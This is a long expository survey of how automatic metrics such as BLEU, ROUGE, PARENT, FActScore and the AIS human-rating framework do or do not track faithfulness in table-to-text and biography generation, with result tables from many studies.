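Given the correlations, StATA is the better guide, but nobody rated these outputs. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that Swahili does well because it shares vocabulary with several of the other languages. Alternatively, StATA may have learned to give Swahili text high scores, because raters accepted Swahili sentences more often than any others. A model trained on Swahili could then score higher if it sometimes answers in Swahili when it should write Hausa.

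### Using StATA in place of people

Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, tested two more scores against the same ratings. BERTScore's correlation with attributability was 0.12. The correlation was 0.22 for FactKB, a classifier trained to check summaries against articles, when it was given the table in place of the article.

Haussmann also retrained StATA on a smaller mT5 and got 0.59. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because Haussmann split the rated sentences at random. Each table has several sentences in several languages, so many of the tables in the test set must also have appeared in training. Gehrmann and colleagues had kept the training and test tables separate.

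The retrained StATA then served to evaluate a new method. Before describing a table, a model writes a "blueprint" of questions and answers, such as how many children young women in Nigeria would like to have (6.8), and then turns it into a sentence. The idea is to tie the sentence to specific facts. These are the results for a small English model:

| Score | Without blueprints | With blueprints |
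|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| chrF | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| FactKB | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| StATA | 0.513 | 0.523 |

Scores that use references fell, while those that use the table rose. Haussmann concludes that blueprints make English outputs more attributable, and that the fall in BLEU further confirms that BLEU is unsuitable for TaTA.

The conclusion is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. Haussmann could not afford human raters, so no person compared the two sets of outputs. The paper argues that an increase of 0.1 in StATA is large because this version's scores vary only between about 0.49 and 0.72, but the actual increase was 0.01. When Haussmann trained a small model on all the languages with translated blueprints, BLEU fell from 0.16 to 0.12 and StATA from 0.552 to 0.542. If a rise of 0.01 counts as an improvement in English, that fall in StATA should count as a deterioration.

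Haussmann also read some of the outputs, which included "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent". The number may be right, but the comparison makes no sense.

### Newer language models

The models in TaTA date from before ChatGPT, and the small ones often produced gibberish. Later models rarely do, so their output gives metrics few easy cases. *Revisiting Automated Evaluation for Long-form Table Question Answering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,988 answers by language models, including GPT-4o, to questions about Wikipedia tables. The questions came from FeTaQA, with answers of about a sentence, and QTSumm, with answers of about a paragraph. Two students rated each answer for faithfulness from 1 to 5, with good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). The paper has no fluency ratings, because a preliminary study had found the answers fluent and free of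 grammatical errors.

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness, FeTaQA | QTSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Table entailment classifier (TAPAS) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.63 | 0.47 |

These are segment-level correlations, averaged over the questions. BLEU does far better than ROUGE-L, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps BLEU, which measures precision, penalises rambling answers that raters also disliked. The human raters considered whether an answer addressed the question as well as whether it was faithful. GPT-4o's ratings of comprehensiveness matched the human faithfulness ratings better than its own faithfulness ratings did (0.65 and 0.49).

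*FreshTab* (2025), by Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, uses tables from Wikipedia pages newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. The tables have no reference texts. Crowd workers marked errors in statements by four open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. On a set of tables with varied topics, they marked 30 to 38 incorrect or misleading passages per 100 statements, depending on the model. Some errors came from misreading what a table covers. For example, one model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only the awards for *Bird*.

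Two classifiers trained to judge whether a table supports a statement had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12 with the human annotations. Llama 3.3, used as a judge, reached 0.53. One of the classifiers, TAPEX, did better on simple statements than on those that require counting or comparing, according to a manual inspection.

As with Swahili, the conclusion depended on the choice of score. For all four models, people marked fewer incorrect or misleading passages in descriptions of the new, varied tables than in descriptions of an older collection that the models might have seen in training. Onderková and colleagues attribute this partly to the models writing simpler statements about unfamiliar tables. TAPEX, however, gave all four models lower scores on the new tables, which on its own would suggest memorisation of the older ones.

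Neither of the last two classifiers uses references, so FreshTab can't show how ROUGE or BLEU would do. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* runs a small test of this on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. With no examples in the prompt, LLaDA scored 11.3 out of 100 on BLEU, and an entailment classifier gave its sentences an average probability of 0.78 of following from the table. With five examples, BLEU nearly doubled to 22.0, but the entailment probability fell to 0.52.

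The examples may be the reason. For one table, the input gives a year, a film (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn), but not the actor. The reference names the actor, Alma Jodorowsky, probably because the original Wikipedia page was about Jodorowsky and the study kept only the highlighted cells. From examples like this, LLaDA can learn that a description should name somebody. It wrote that Maisie Williams had played Evelyn, which follows the form of the reference but has no basis in the table.

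The study also compared LLaDA with a version trained further on such pairs. With three examples in the prompt, their ROUGE-L scores were nearly the same, at 0.468 for the original and 0.474 for the retrained version. People judged 14 of the original's 30 outputs to be faithful, but only 8 of the retrained version's 30. With so few outputs, this difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the difference in ROUGE-L scores.

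## Biographies: similar scores, different faithfulness

A larger study of biographies shows that ROUGE can rise while faithfulness falls, which thirty outputs are too few to show. In *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) built a test set of 2,249 infoboxes about invented people, with an average of 2.1 reference biographies each.

Yuan and colleagues invented their subjects because WikiBio's references often include facts that aren't in their tables, and its subjects are real people whom a language model may have learned about in training. When they gave a large model the name of the singer Al Alberts, with three sample biographies but no table, it correctly wrote that Alberts had founded the Four Aces.

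For SynthBio, a language model drafted the infoboxes and people corrected them. The model then drafted three biographies for each infobox. Editors deleted whatever the infobox did not support, such as a multiple sclerosis diagnosis, and added facts the draft had left out. They discarded 43% of the drafts and changed nearly all the others. A few errors remained. For example, the infobox gives the philosopher Mari Rami's birth year as 1901, but the biography gives 1931. Still, crowd workers gave the SynthBio references an average of 3.75 out of 4 for faithfulness, compared with 2.5 for WikiBio's.

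### One model, two ways of choosing words

Yuan and colleagues trained Google's language model T5 on WikiBio and had it describe the tables in both test sets. T5 writes one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one.

Beam search looks for the text that is most probable as a whole. Yuan and colleagues used a beam size of 4, so the program keeps four unfinished texts at a time. It extends each with every possible next word, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the four most probable results. At the end it returns the most probable finished text.

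Sampling picks the next word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. People use it because it gives more varied text. Yuan and colleagues used top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, which allows only the 40 most probable words at each step.

Suppose T5 has written "ana ruiz was born in" and gives a probability of 0.8 to "lima", the city in the table, and a total of 0.2 to other cities. With the same model and table, beam search will almost always produce "lima", while sampling will produce a wrong city one time in five. If a biography states six facts and each has a probability of 0.8, only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the sampled biographies will get them all right.

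These are the results for the largest T5, with 783 million parameters. Faithfulness is the average human rating from 1 to 4.

| Test set and decoding method | ROUGE-L | BLEURT | BLEURT-20 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBio, beam search | 20.4 | −0.567 | 0.364 | 3.7 |
| SynthBio, sampling | 22.6 | −0.538 | 0.326 | 2.5 |
| WikiBio, beam search | 41.9 | −0.190 | 0.480 | 3.16 |
| WikiBio, sampling | 35.0 | −1.000 | 0.177 | 2.3 |

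On SynthBio, switching from beam search to sampling raised ROUGE and the original BLEURT, so a developer who relied on either metric would have chosen sampling. But human ratings of faithfulness fell by 1.2 points. A rating of 4 means that the infobox contains nearly everything in the biography, 3 means more than half, and 2 means less than half. A developer couldn't have detected the drop from fluency either, since raters found 99% of the beam-search texts and 98% of the sampled ones fluent.

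The rise in ROUGE is more robust than the rise in BLEURT. ROUGE rose with all three sizes of T5 that Yuan and colleagues tested, and also when they used the unedited drafts as references. BLEURT rose only for the largest T5 with the edited references, and fell in the other five comparisons. BLEURT-20, the updated version, did better here because it fell in all six. Still, a drop from 0.364 to 0.326 hardly reflects how much less faithful the biographies had become.

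On WikiBio, ROUGE and both versions of BLEURT fell along with faithfulness. One possible reason for the difference is length. An extra word raises the expected F score if its chance of matching the reference is more than half the current score, as the algebra for divergent references showed. At a ROUGE of 42 out of 100, that chance must exceed 21%, but at 20 it must exceed only 10%, which common words like "the" and "was" can easily do. Beam search tends to favour short texts, because each further word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The sampled texts also mentioned slightly more of the table (37% of the fields instead of 33% on SynthBio), which suggests that they were longer. Yuan and colleagues don't report output lengths, so this is a guess.

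The human ratings cover samples of 400 texts, while the automatic scores cover the full test sets (72,831 tables for WikiBio). Sampling error can't explain a drop of 1.2 points, because the standard error for 400 ratings on a four-point scale is about 0.1 at most. The coarseness of the scale matters more. A biography with one invented detail can still get a 4, so an average of 3.7 doesn't mean that most of the beam-search biographies were free of fabrications. Yuan and colleagues report rater agreement for coverage and fluency, but not for faithfulness.

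### A higher score on the less faithful outputs

With beam search, ROUGE was twice as high on WikiBio as on SynthBio, yet people found the SynthBio outputs more faithful. Yuan and colleagues had expected higher scores on SynthBio because its references contain very little information that isn't in the table. They conclude that WikiBio's poor references inflate its scores, presumably because T5 learned from similar references.

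This is plausible, but the references also differ in how much of the table they report. SynthBio's references mention 86% of the fields and WikiBio's mention 44%, while T5's outputs mention about a third for both datasets. An output that leaves out most of a detailed reference will have a low ROUGE score even if every word is faithful. The gap in ROUGE therefore has at least two causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

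The SynthBio outputs may have been more faithful partly because SynthBio's infoboxes have about 20 fields instead of 12, so they are more likely to support a typical statement. T5 also can't add memorized facts about people who never existed.

PARENT, which uses the table as well as the reference, only partly tracked faithfulness. When T5 switched to sampling, faithfulness and PARENT precision both fell, with precision dropping from 0.736 to 0.562 on SynthBio and from 0.850 to 0.622 on WikiBio. But precision was higher on WikiBio than on SynthBio, even though people found the WikiBio outputs less faithful.

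In Yuan and colleagues' results table, the PARENT F-score for SynthBio rises from 0.027 with beam search to 0.049 with sampling. They suspect that the sampled words overlap with the infobox by chance, but a mistake in the table seems more likely. An F-score lies between precision and recall, yet the table's beam-search F-scores all match recall to three decimals, even where precision is 27 times as high. Recalculating F from the average precision and recall gives 0.052 for beam search and 0.053 for sampling. If this is right, the PARENT F-score barely changed while faithfulness fell sharply.

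### Making a model more faithful and lowering its BLEU

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) made a WikiBio model more faithful without discarding any training data. The method tags each training example by how much of the reference the table fails to support, and the model learns what references with each tag look like. When the model describes a new table, it is given the tag for the fifth of examples with the least unsupported text.

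One version of the tag depends on word overlap. If $W_y$ is the set of words in the reference and $W_x$ the set of words in the table, the estimated share of unsupported content is

$$1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

The reference "ana ruiz is a painter who trained in paris" has nine different words, and six of them are missing from Ana Ruiz's table, so the estimate is 0.67. For "ana ruiz is a painter born in lima in 1950" it is 0.44. Both estimates are too high because they count words like "is" and "a", but sorting examples into fifths depends only on their order.

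The other version uses two language models, only one of which is given the table. Suppose the reference calls somebody "a french writer" and the table lists the occupation but not the nationality. After "a", the model with the table predicts "writer" and gives "french" almost no probability. The model without the table gives "french" a higher probability because it leaves some for every nationality. When the model with the table predicts the wrong word and the model without it gives the reference's word a higher probability, Filippova takes this as a sign that the word didn't come from the table, and counts it. Unlike word overlap, this method allows for inferences from the table. For example, one reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a footballer and manager. The table has no occupation field, but it lists his clubs and his years as manager.

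Three people rated each model's output for each of 200 tables. The comparison includes two earlier models, one by Liu and colleagues with the best published BLEU score on WikiBio, and one by Tian and colleagues designed to avoid unsupported content.

| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT F | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 45.4 | 74.0 | 52.8 | 41% | 55% | 4.7 |
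| Ordinary model | 41.0 | 75.9 | 51.8 | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tian and colleagues | 38.1 | 79.5 | 51.4 | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |
| With word-overlap tags | 36.5 | 79.5 | 51.7 | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| With language-model tags | 36.1 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The model with the highest BLEU score was the least faithful, and the model with the most faithful sentences scored nine BLEU points lower. Comparing the ordinary model with the same model plus language-model tags is fairer, because the outputs of both mention 4.5 table cells on average. The tags raised the share of faithful sentences from 51% to 66% and lowered BLEU by five points.

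Across the five models, the share of faithful sentences has a correlation of −0.94 with BLEU, −0.74 with the PARENT F-score, and 0.98 with PARENT precision. The exact values mean little because there are only five data points and Filippova's models are closely related. The signs are still informative, because a researcher who reports only PARENT's F-score would miss that its precision rises with faithfulness.

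The arithmetic of F explains why. When precision *P* is higher than recall *R*, a small change in recall moves *F* more than the same change in precision does, by a factor of

$$\frac{\partial F/\partial R}{\partial F/\partial P} = \left(\frac{P}{R}\right)^2$$

Liu and colleagues' model has a precision of 74 and a recall of 44. At those values, a one-point change in recall moves the F-score nearly 3 times as much as a one-point change in precision. The model with word-overlap tags has 5.5 points more precision but 3.1 points less recall, so its F-score is lower. Filippova argues that unsupported statements do more harm than omissions, which would call for giving precision more weight than recall.

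Which model is most faithful depends on whether "mostly faithful" sentences count as faithful. Raters often used this label for inferences, such as calling somebody born in Paris French. If these sentences count, Tian and colleagues' model ranks first, at 92%. Liu and colleagues' model ranks last either way.

Filippova does not explain why Liu and colleagues' model has a high BLEU score, but WikiBio's divergent references may well be the reason. Current systems may show a milder version of the problem. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers many domains besides biography, reports that people saw large differences in fidelity between models, and that similarity scores understated these differences by a factor of up to 28.

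### Whole biographies written from web pages

A full Wikipedia-style article is a harder case because neither the source nor the reference is a short list of facts. In *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, Fan and Gardent (2022) built a system that takes a person's name and occupation, searches the web (excluding Wikipedia), and writes a biography one section at a time. The source is a set of web pages, and the reference is the person's Wikipedia article.

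The test set contained 1,527 biographies of women, who often have less material about them online. BART, a standard language model given only the beginning of the search results, scored 17.4 on ROUGE-L. Selecting the sentences most relevant to each section raised the score to 18.8, and adding a memory of the previous section raised it to 19.3.

For 100 sections, an annotator compared each generated sentence with the reference section and with the web documents that the system cited. The reference did not contain 68% of the generated information, and the web documents supported only 17% of this added information. So about 12% of all the generated information was only in the web documents, and 56% was in neither the web documents nor the reference.

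The 56% can include true statements, so it doesn't measure how much the system made up. A Wikipedia article may leave out a true fact about someone's schooling, for example. The annotators also had to count a whole sentence as absent from the reference if any part of it was, so a sentence giving a birthplace and birth year counted as added information if the reference gave only the birthplace. The web evidence was also thin. Fan and Gardent checked 250 sentences from the real Wikipedia articles and found that about half of their information wasn't in the web evidence either, so text written by human editors would often look fabricated by the same test.

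However, the system was supposed to write from those web pages, so even a true statement is unfaithful if none of them supports it. Fan and Gardent's figures are consistent with a lot of unfaithful text, but we can't tell how much because of the rule about partly supported sentences.

Nobody rated the BART biographies, so the study can't show whether they were more faithful as well as scoring 1.9 ROUGE points higher. The higher score could have come from small changes in wording, since ROUGE-L was below 20 and most of the generated information was absent from the reference. Only one annotator judged each section that was rated.

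Counting the words a biography shares with web pages doesn't work much better. Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, had a Google model write about 81 people with Wikipedia pages. They measured ROUGE precision against web pages, without reference biographies, and ran an automatic entailment check. When the model wrote from memory, its ROUGE-1 precision was 56 out of 100, but none of the biographies was fully attributable according to the check, and on average 14% of the sentences in each passed. When the model first planned the biography and ran searches for each part, ROUGE-1 precision reached 99.6 and 85% of the biographies were fully attributable. ROUGE rose with attribution, but a score of 56 may sound respectable even though most sentences in those biographies failed the check.

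### Splitting a biography into atomic facts

Godbole and colleagues quote a biography of the author Lorrie Moore written by another language model, Falcon 180B. It describes Moore as an American writer born in Glasgow, Kentucky, in 1957, but she was born in Glens Falls, New York. It would be wrong to call the sentence supported, though calling it unsupported would be strict because the other details are correct.

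Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, avoid the choice by splitting sentences into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The sentence about Moore contains four: American, writer, born in Glasgow, born in 1957. Three of them are right, so the sentence scores 0.75. In general, if $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a biography *y* and *C* is the knowledge source, the score is

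$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues assume that support is beyond dispute, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there.

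The same method works with a table as the source. The sentence "ana ruiz was born in quito in 1950 and worked as a painter" contains three atomic facts, two of which the table supports, so it scores 0.67. The reordered sentence with Lima scores 1.00, although its ROUGE-1 score was lower (0.87 versus 0.92). The check also produces a list showing which fact failed. In a biography with 35 facts, one wrong birthplace would lower the score by only 0.03, but a reader could still find it in the list.

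FActScore doesn't measure faithfulness in quite this sense, because the models receive no source. Min and colleagues asked three systems for a biography of each of 183 people. Freelancers corrected a machine-generated list of the atomic facts in each biography, and others labelled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

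| System | Facts per biography | Prompts answered | FActScore | Supported share of the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 99.5% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 85.8% | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 40.8 | 90.7% | 71.5% | 85% |

The systems date from 2022 and 2023, so these figures are historical. The last column is derived from the published shares of each label, which show that irrelevant facts lower the FActScore just as unsupported ones do. This lowers PerplexityAI's score most, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its score of 71.5% therefore doesn't mean that more than a quarter of its statements about people were unsupported.

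All three systems scored lower on biographies of obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the most rarely mentioned. Scores also fell towards the end of a biography, probably because the opening gives well-known facts such as nationality and profession, and because one mistake leads to others.

Facts in biographies can also lack support for several reasons. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the biography, for instance by giving another year. Another seven facts were missing from the page where one would expect them. For example, one biography gave the actress Julia Faye a part in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither Faye's page nor the film's mentions it. The other ten cases included subjective remarks, annotators' mistakes and an error in Wikipedia. *It's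 All Training* (2026) separates such cases by labelling each fact as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but its FActScore is still the share of all facts that are supported, so an inconclusive fact lowers the score as much as a contradicted one.

Since paying people to check every new model would be expensive, Min and colleagues also automated the procedure. One language model lists the facts, a search program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another model decides whether each fact is true. The choice of models has a large effect on the score. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared the two original versions with its own, which uses open models. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1, 59.9 and 50.1 in the three versions. The ranking of the ten systems hardly changed, except that GPT-4 and ChatGPT swapped places in one version. An automatic FActScore is therefore more useful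 for ranking systems than for estimating how much of a biography is supported.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI used the FActScore prompts to test GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its older model o3 listed the claims in each biography and checked them on the web. Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, give the share of claims with errors:

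| Model | With web access | Without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | not in the chart | 5.6% |

GPT-5 did much better than o3, with and without web access. But progress wasn't steady, since o3 without web access made over four times as many errors per claim as the older GPT-4o.

These numbers aren't comparable with the 58.3% for ChatGPT, so they don't show that errors fell from 42% to 4%. OpenAI checked claims against the whole web instead of Wikipedia, and only claims relevant to the prompt. The choice of source alone can make a large difference. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same biographies against both sources. For a base model without extra training for factuality, the web supported 35% of the claims in an average biography, and the person's Wikipedia article supported only 14%.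 Across the methods in the study, Wikipedia supported about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia were also supported by the web.

The ranking also depended on the source used for checking. Models trained with FactGRPO and FLAME, two methods for improving factuality, did worse than the base model when the researchers checked claims on the web, but better when they checked them against Wikipedia.

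Small models that run without web access still make many mistakes. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), Qwen-3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, got 41% of its claims right in English biographies and 27% in Hindi ones before further training.

A biography can also get a high FActScore by saying little, because the score measures only precision. Min and colleagues cite a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she got back into the line of succession. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of unanswered prompts alongside the score. In their automatic evaluation, the open models Alpaca and Vicuna had nearly the same precision at equal size, but Vicuna gave about 51 facts per biography and Alpaca 17.

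Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, used this trade-off deliberately. Mistral-7B, an older and fairly small model, wrote biographies of 183 people. Wikipedia supported at least 80% of the facts in only 15.9% of the biographies, and all of the facts in none of them. Telling the model to include only information it was confident about didn't help. Gong and colleagues then trained it on biographies with the facts it was least confident about removed. When they asked this version for complete certainty, 23.6% of its biographies contained only supported facts.

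Precision alone would reward such a model for leaving out nearly everything. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures recall for the same 183 people, giving more weight to important facts. Measuring recall requires deciding what a biography should mention, which is easier when the source is a complete set of data. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) used such a source to test GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and other models in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In all three languages, the models ranked differently by precision than by an F-score that also counts how much of the data a text covers.

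## How people check whether a text is attributable to its source

The biography studies treated partly faithful texts differently, so their human ratings are hard to compare. In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues introduced a single test for tables, news articles and conversations, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). They published a journal version in 2023. Raters compare the output with its source and don't need a reference text.

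### The "according to" test

A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*". A reader of Ana Quispe's four-line table would agree with "According to this table, Ana Quispe was born in Lima", but not with "According to this table, Ana Quispe trained in Paris", even if she did train there.

The formal definition adds a time and a level of confidence. The time matters because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be false one year and true the next. The reader must agree "with a chosen level of confidence", so researchers can decide how strict to be about likely but unstated facts, such as whether Quispe speaks Spanish. Rashkin and colleagues gave their raters fairly strict instructions. Raters accept only what they can infer directly from the source, so they would probably reject the claim that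 Quispe speaks Spanish. They also consider whether the source's writer would agree with the wording, a standard taken from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR.

Raters may do arithmetic. If a source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, raters can judge a sentence giving 558 minutes for the trilogy to be attributable. But they have to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the sentence means the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that their typical reader is idealized, since real raters differ in what they know and how strict they are.

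### Working out what a sentence means

The main example is a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks for Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old".

On its own, "He was 25 years old" can't be checked against a source, because it leaves out who was 25 and when. Adding the name isn't enough, since "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for only one year of his life. The rater has to use the conversation to work out the full meaning, which is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call this full statement an explicature, and it is what goes after "according to".

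The source in the example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but the dates show that he was 25 when the album came out, so the reply counts as attributable.

A sentence fails the check if its meaning isn't clear from the conversation, whatever the source contains. For example, "the band was The Beatles" fails as a reply to the question about Harrison's age. Questions and commands also fail, because they make no sense after "according to".

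A table description has no earlier conversation to rely on, so it must be clear by itself. The instructions give "Bradman scored 299" as an example of an unclear description, because it leaves out what he scored it in. Raters also rejected a real output, "On 18 July 2016, 8,777 were suspended."

### What the raters do

For a table description, the procedure is as follows.

1. The rater reads the description without seeing the table, and answers whether all of it is understandable. If not, the rating ends there.
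2. The table appears, along with its title and accompanying text, with the cells that the system had to describe highlighted. The rater answers whether the table and its text fully support the description.

At either step, the rater can flag an item as unsuitable. Reasons include missing parts, garbled characters, and a source that only an expert could follow, such as a table of isotopes.

Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because people who can see it tend to fill in what the output leaves out. Given the output "She was born in Lima in 1950" next to Ana Ruiz's table, most people would supply the name without noticing that it was missing. A reader without the table can't do that. Rashkin and colleagues say that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict answers, but they give no figures for ratings made with the source visible from the start.

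Raters answer the second question yes or no, and one unsupported detail makes the answer no. In one example from the instructions, a response gives the opening date of the New York subway as "late 1904". The source gives only 1904, so the word "late" makes the response fail. Rashkin and colleagues also have raters judge the whole output at once, because two statements that the source supports separately can be misleading together, for instance when events are in the wrong order or a pronoun refers to the wrong person.

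Longer texts are more likely to fail this rule. If each detail has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a sentence with six details passes 83% of the time, but a biography with 35 passes only 34% of the time. AIS scores are therefore not comparable between texts of very different lengths, and for long biographies a count of supported atomic facts is more informative.

The raters were nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, with no background in linguistics. In a pilot, they had to write a reason for every answer, and Rashkin and colleagues used these reasons to find misunderstandings and improve the instructions. Five annotators then rated each output, and the majority answer became the final rating. With practice, the average time to rate a table description fell to 194 seconds, so five ratings took about 16 minutes in total. News summaries took longer, at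 264 seconds per rating, because the articles are long.

Rashkin and colleagues also tried other designs on 200 news summaries, with new and untrained raters. They dropped the question about understandability, replaced yes and no with a five-point scale, or had people rate each sentence separately. The summarization systems ranked in the same order under every design. Rating by sentence took almost a minute longer per summary. For 50 of the summaries, two of the researchers had agreed on answers. The untrained raters' majority answer matched theirs on 27 with the original design and on 26 to 31 with the others. No design was clearly better, and none did well.

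### Results for answers and table descriptions

The first test used QReCC, a dataset of conversations in which someone asks a series of questions. Rashkin and colleagues took 200 examples for each of several versions of the language model T5. Some versions received the passage that contains the answer, and others received only the conversation, but all answers were checked against the passage. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of all answers that passed both questions.

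| Model | Understandable | Attributable, among understandable answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without further training, with passage, small | 43.0% | 82.6% | 36% |
| T5 without further training, with passage, base | 47.0% | 69.1% | 32% |
| T5 trained on QReCC, no passage, small | 57.8% | 25.2% | 15% |
| T5 trained on QReCC, no passage, base | 59.8% | 21.8% | 13% |
| T5 trained on QReCC, with passage, small | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87% |
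| T5 trained on QReCC, with passage, base | 98.0% | 87.2% | 85% |
| Human reference | 99.0% | 87.8% | 87% |

A model without the passage has to answer from memory or from the conversation, so a sound test of attribution should give it a much lower score than a model with the passage. On AIS, models without the passage scored 22 to 25%, compared with 87 to 88% for models with it. Some of the rejected answers may well be true, but the passage doesn't support them.

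The middle column can mislead because it leaves out the answers that raters couldn't understand. The small model without further training scores 82.6% there, only slightly below the trained one, but more than half of its answers were left out because they failed the first question.

For table descriptions, Rashkin and colleagues used ToTTo and two families of models, T5 and ByT5, which reads text byte by byte.

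| Model | Understandable | Attributable, among understandable descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5, base | 78.9% | 88.5% | 70% |
| ByT5, XL | 79.5% | 86.2% | 69% |
| T5, small | 86.5% | 88.6% | 77% |
| T5, base | 91.1% | 86.6% | 79% |
| T5, XL | 89.4% | 85.1% | 76% |
| Human reference | 83.9% | 91.0% | 76% |

Even among the understandable descriptions, more than one in ten contained something that the table didn't support. The test can't rank these five models by attribution because their percentages lie within 3.5 points of each other. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.6 points, based on 160 to 180 understandable descriptions per model.

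The references do best on attribution, but 16% of them weren't understandable without the table. When texts are judged on both understandability and attribution, the references do no better than the T5 models. The comparison is slightly uneven because the references for ToTTo's test tables aren't public, so Rashkin and colleagues used references for other tables.

### References that fail the test

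Rashkin and colleagues also tested two datasets whose references are attributable to their sources far less often. In CNN/DailyMail, the references are the bullet-point highlights that journalists wrote for news articles. In Wizard of Wikipedia, they are replies in a written conversation by a person who has sentences from Wikipedia to draw on.

| Dataset | References: understandable | References: attributable, among those | Systems: attributable, lowest to highest |
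|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 83.9% | 91.0% | 85.1 to 88.6% |
| QReCC | 99.0% | 87.8% | 21.8 to 87.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 86.0% | 54.1% | 87.2 to 99.4% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 100% | 15.6% | 19.8 to 92.4% |

In CNN/DailyMail and Wizard of Wikipedia, every system that Rashkin and colleagues tested was more attributable than the human references.

The human writers had reasons for adding information that was not in the source. In one CNN/DailyMail highlight, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool is bottom of its division, which is not in the article. The journalist probably assumed that sports readers already knew this. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one writer was given a sentence about the location of Kentucky and replied that their parents came from there. Writers were free to add their own experiences because the aim was an engaging conversation. The source was also just one sentence,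 so almost any further remark would fail the attribution check.

But training a system on such replies, or scoring it by how closely it resembles them, rewards invented details such as parents in Kentucky. Among the understandable replies from an ordinary T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, 39.8% were attributable. The figure was 92.4% for another T5 trained on the same conversations with added tags that steer it towards the source, much like the tags Filippova used for biographies.

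The most attributable system on CNN/DailyMail copies sentences from the article. All but one of its roughly 180 understandable summaries were attributable (99.4%). The other 10% of its summaries weren't understandable, probably because a copied sentence can contain pronouns that refer to an earlier sentence the system left out.

### How far the raters agreed

These figures compare individual ratings. Each percentage is the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer, and alpha is Krippendorff's alpha.

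| Dataset | Understandable: same answer | Alpha | Attributable: same answer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |
| QReCC | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |

Alpha corrects for agreement by chance. Two people who say "yes" to nearly everything will mostly agree by chance, so alpha can be only 0.60 even when 93% of the pairs agree. This happened with the Wizard of Wikipedia texts because nearly all of them were understandable.

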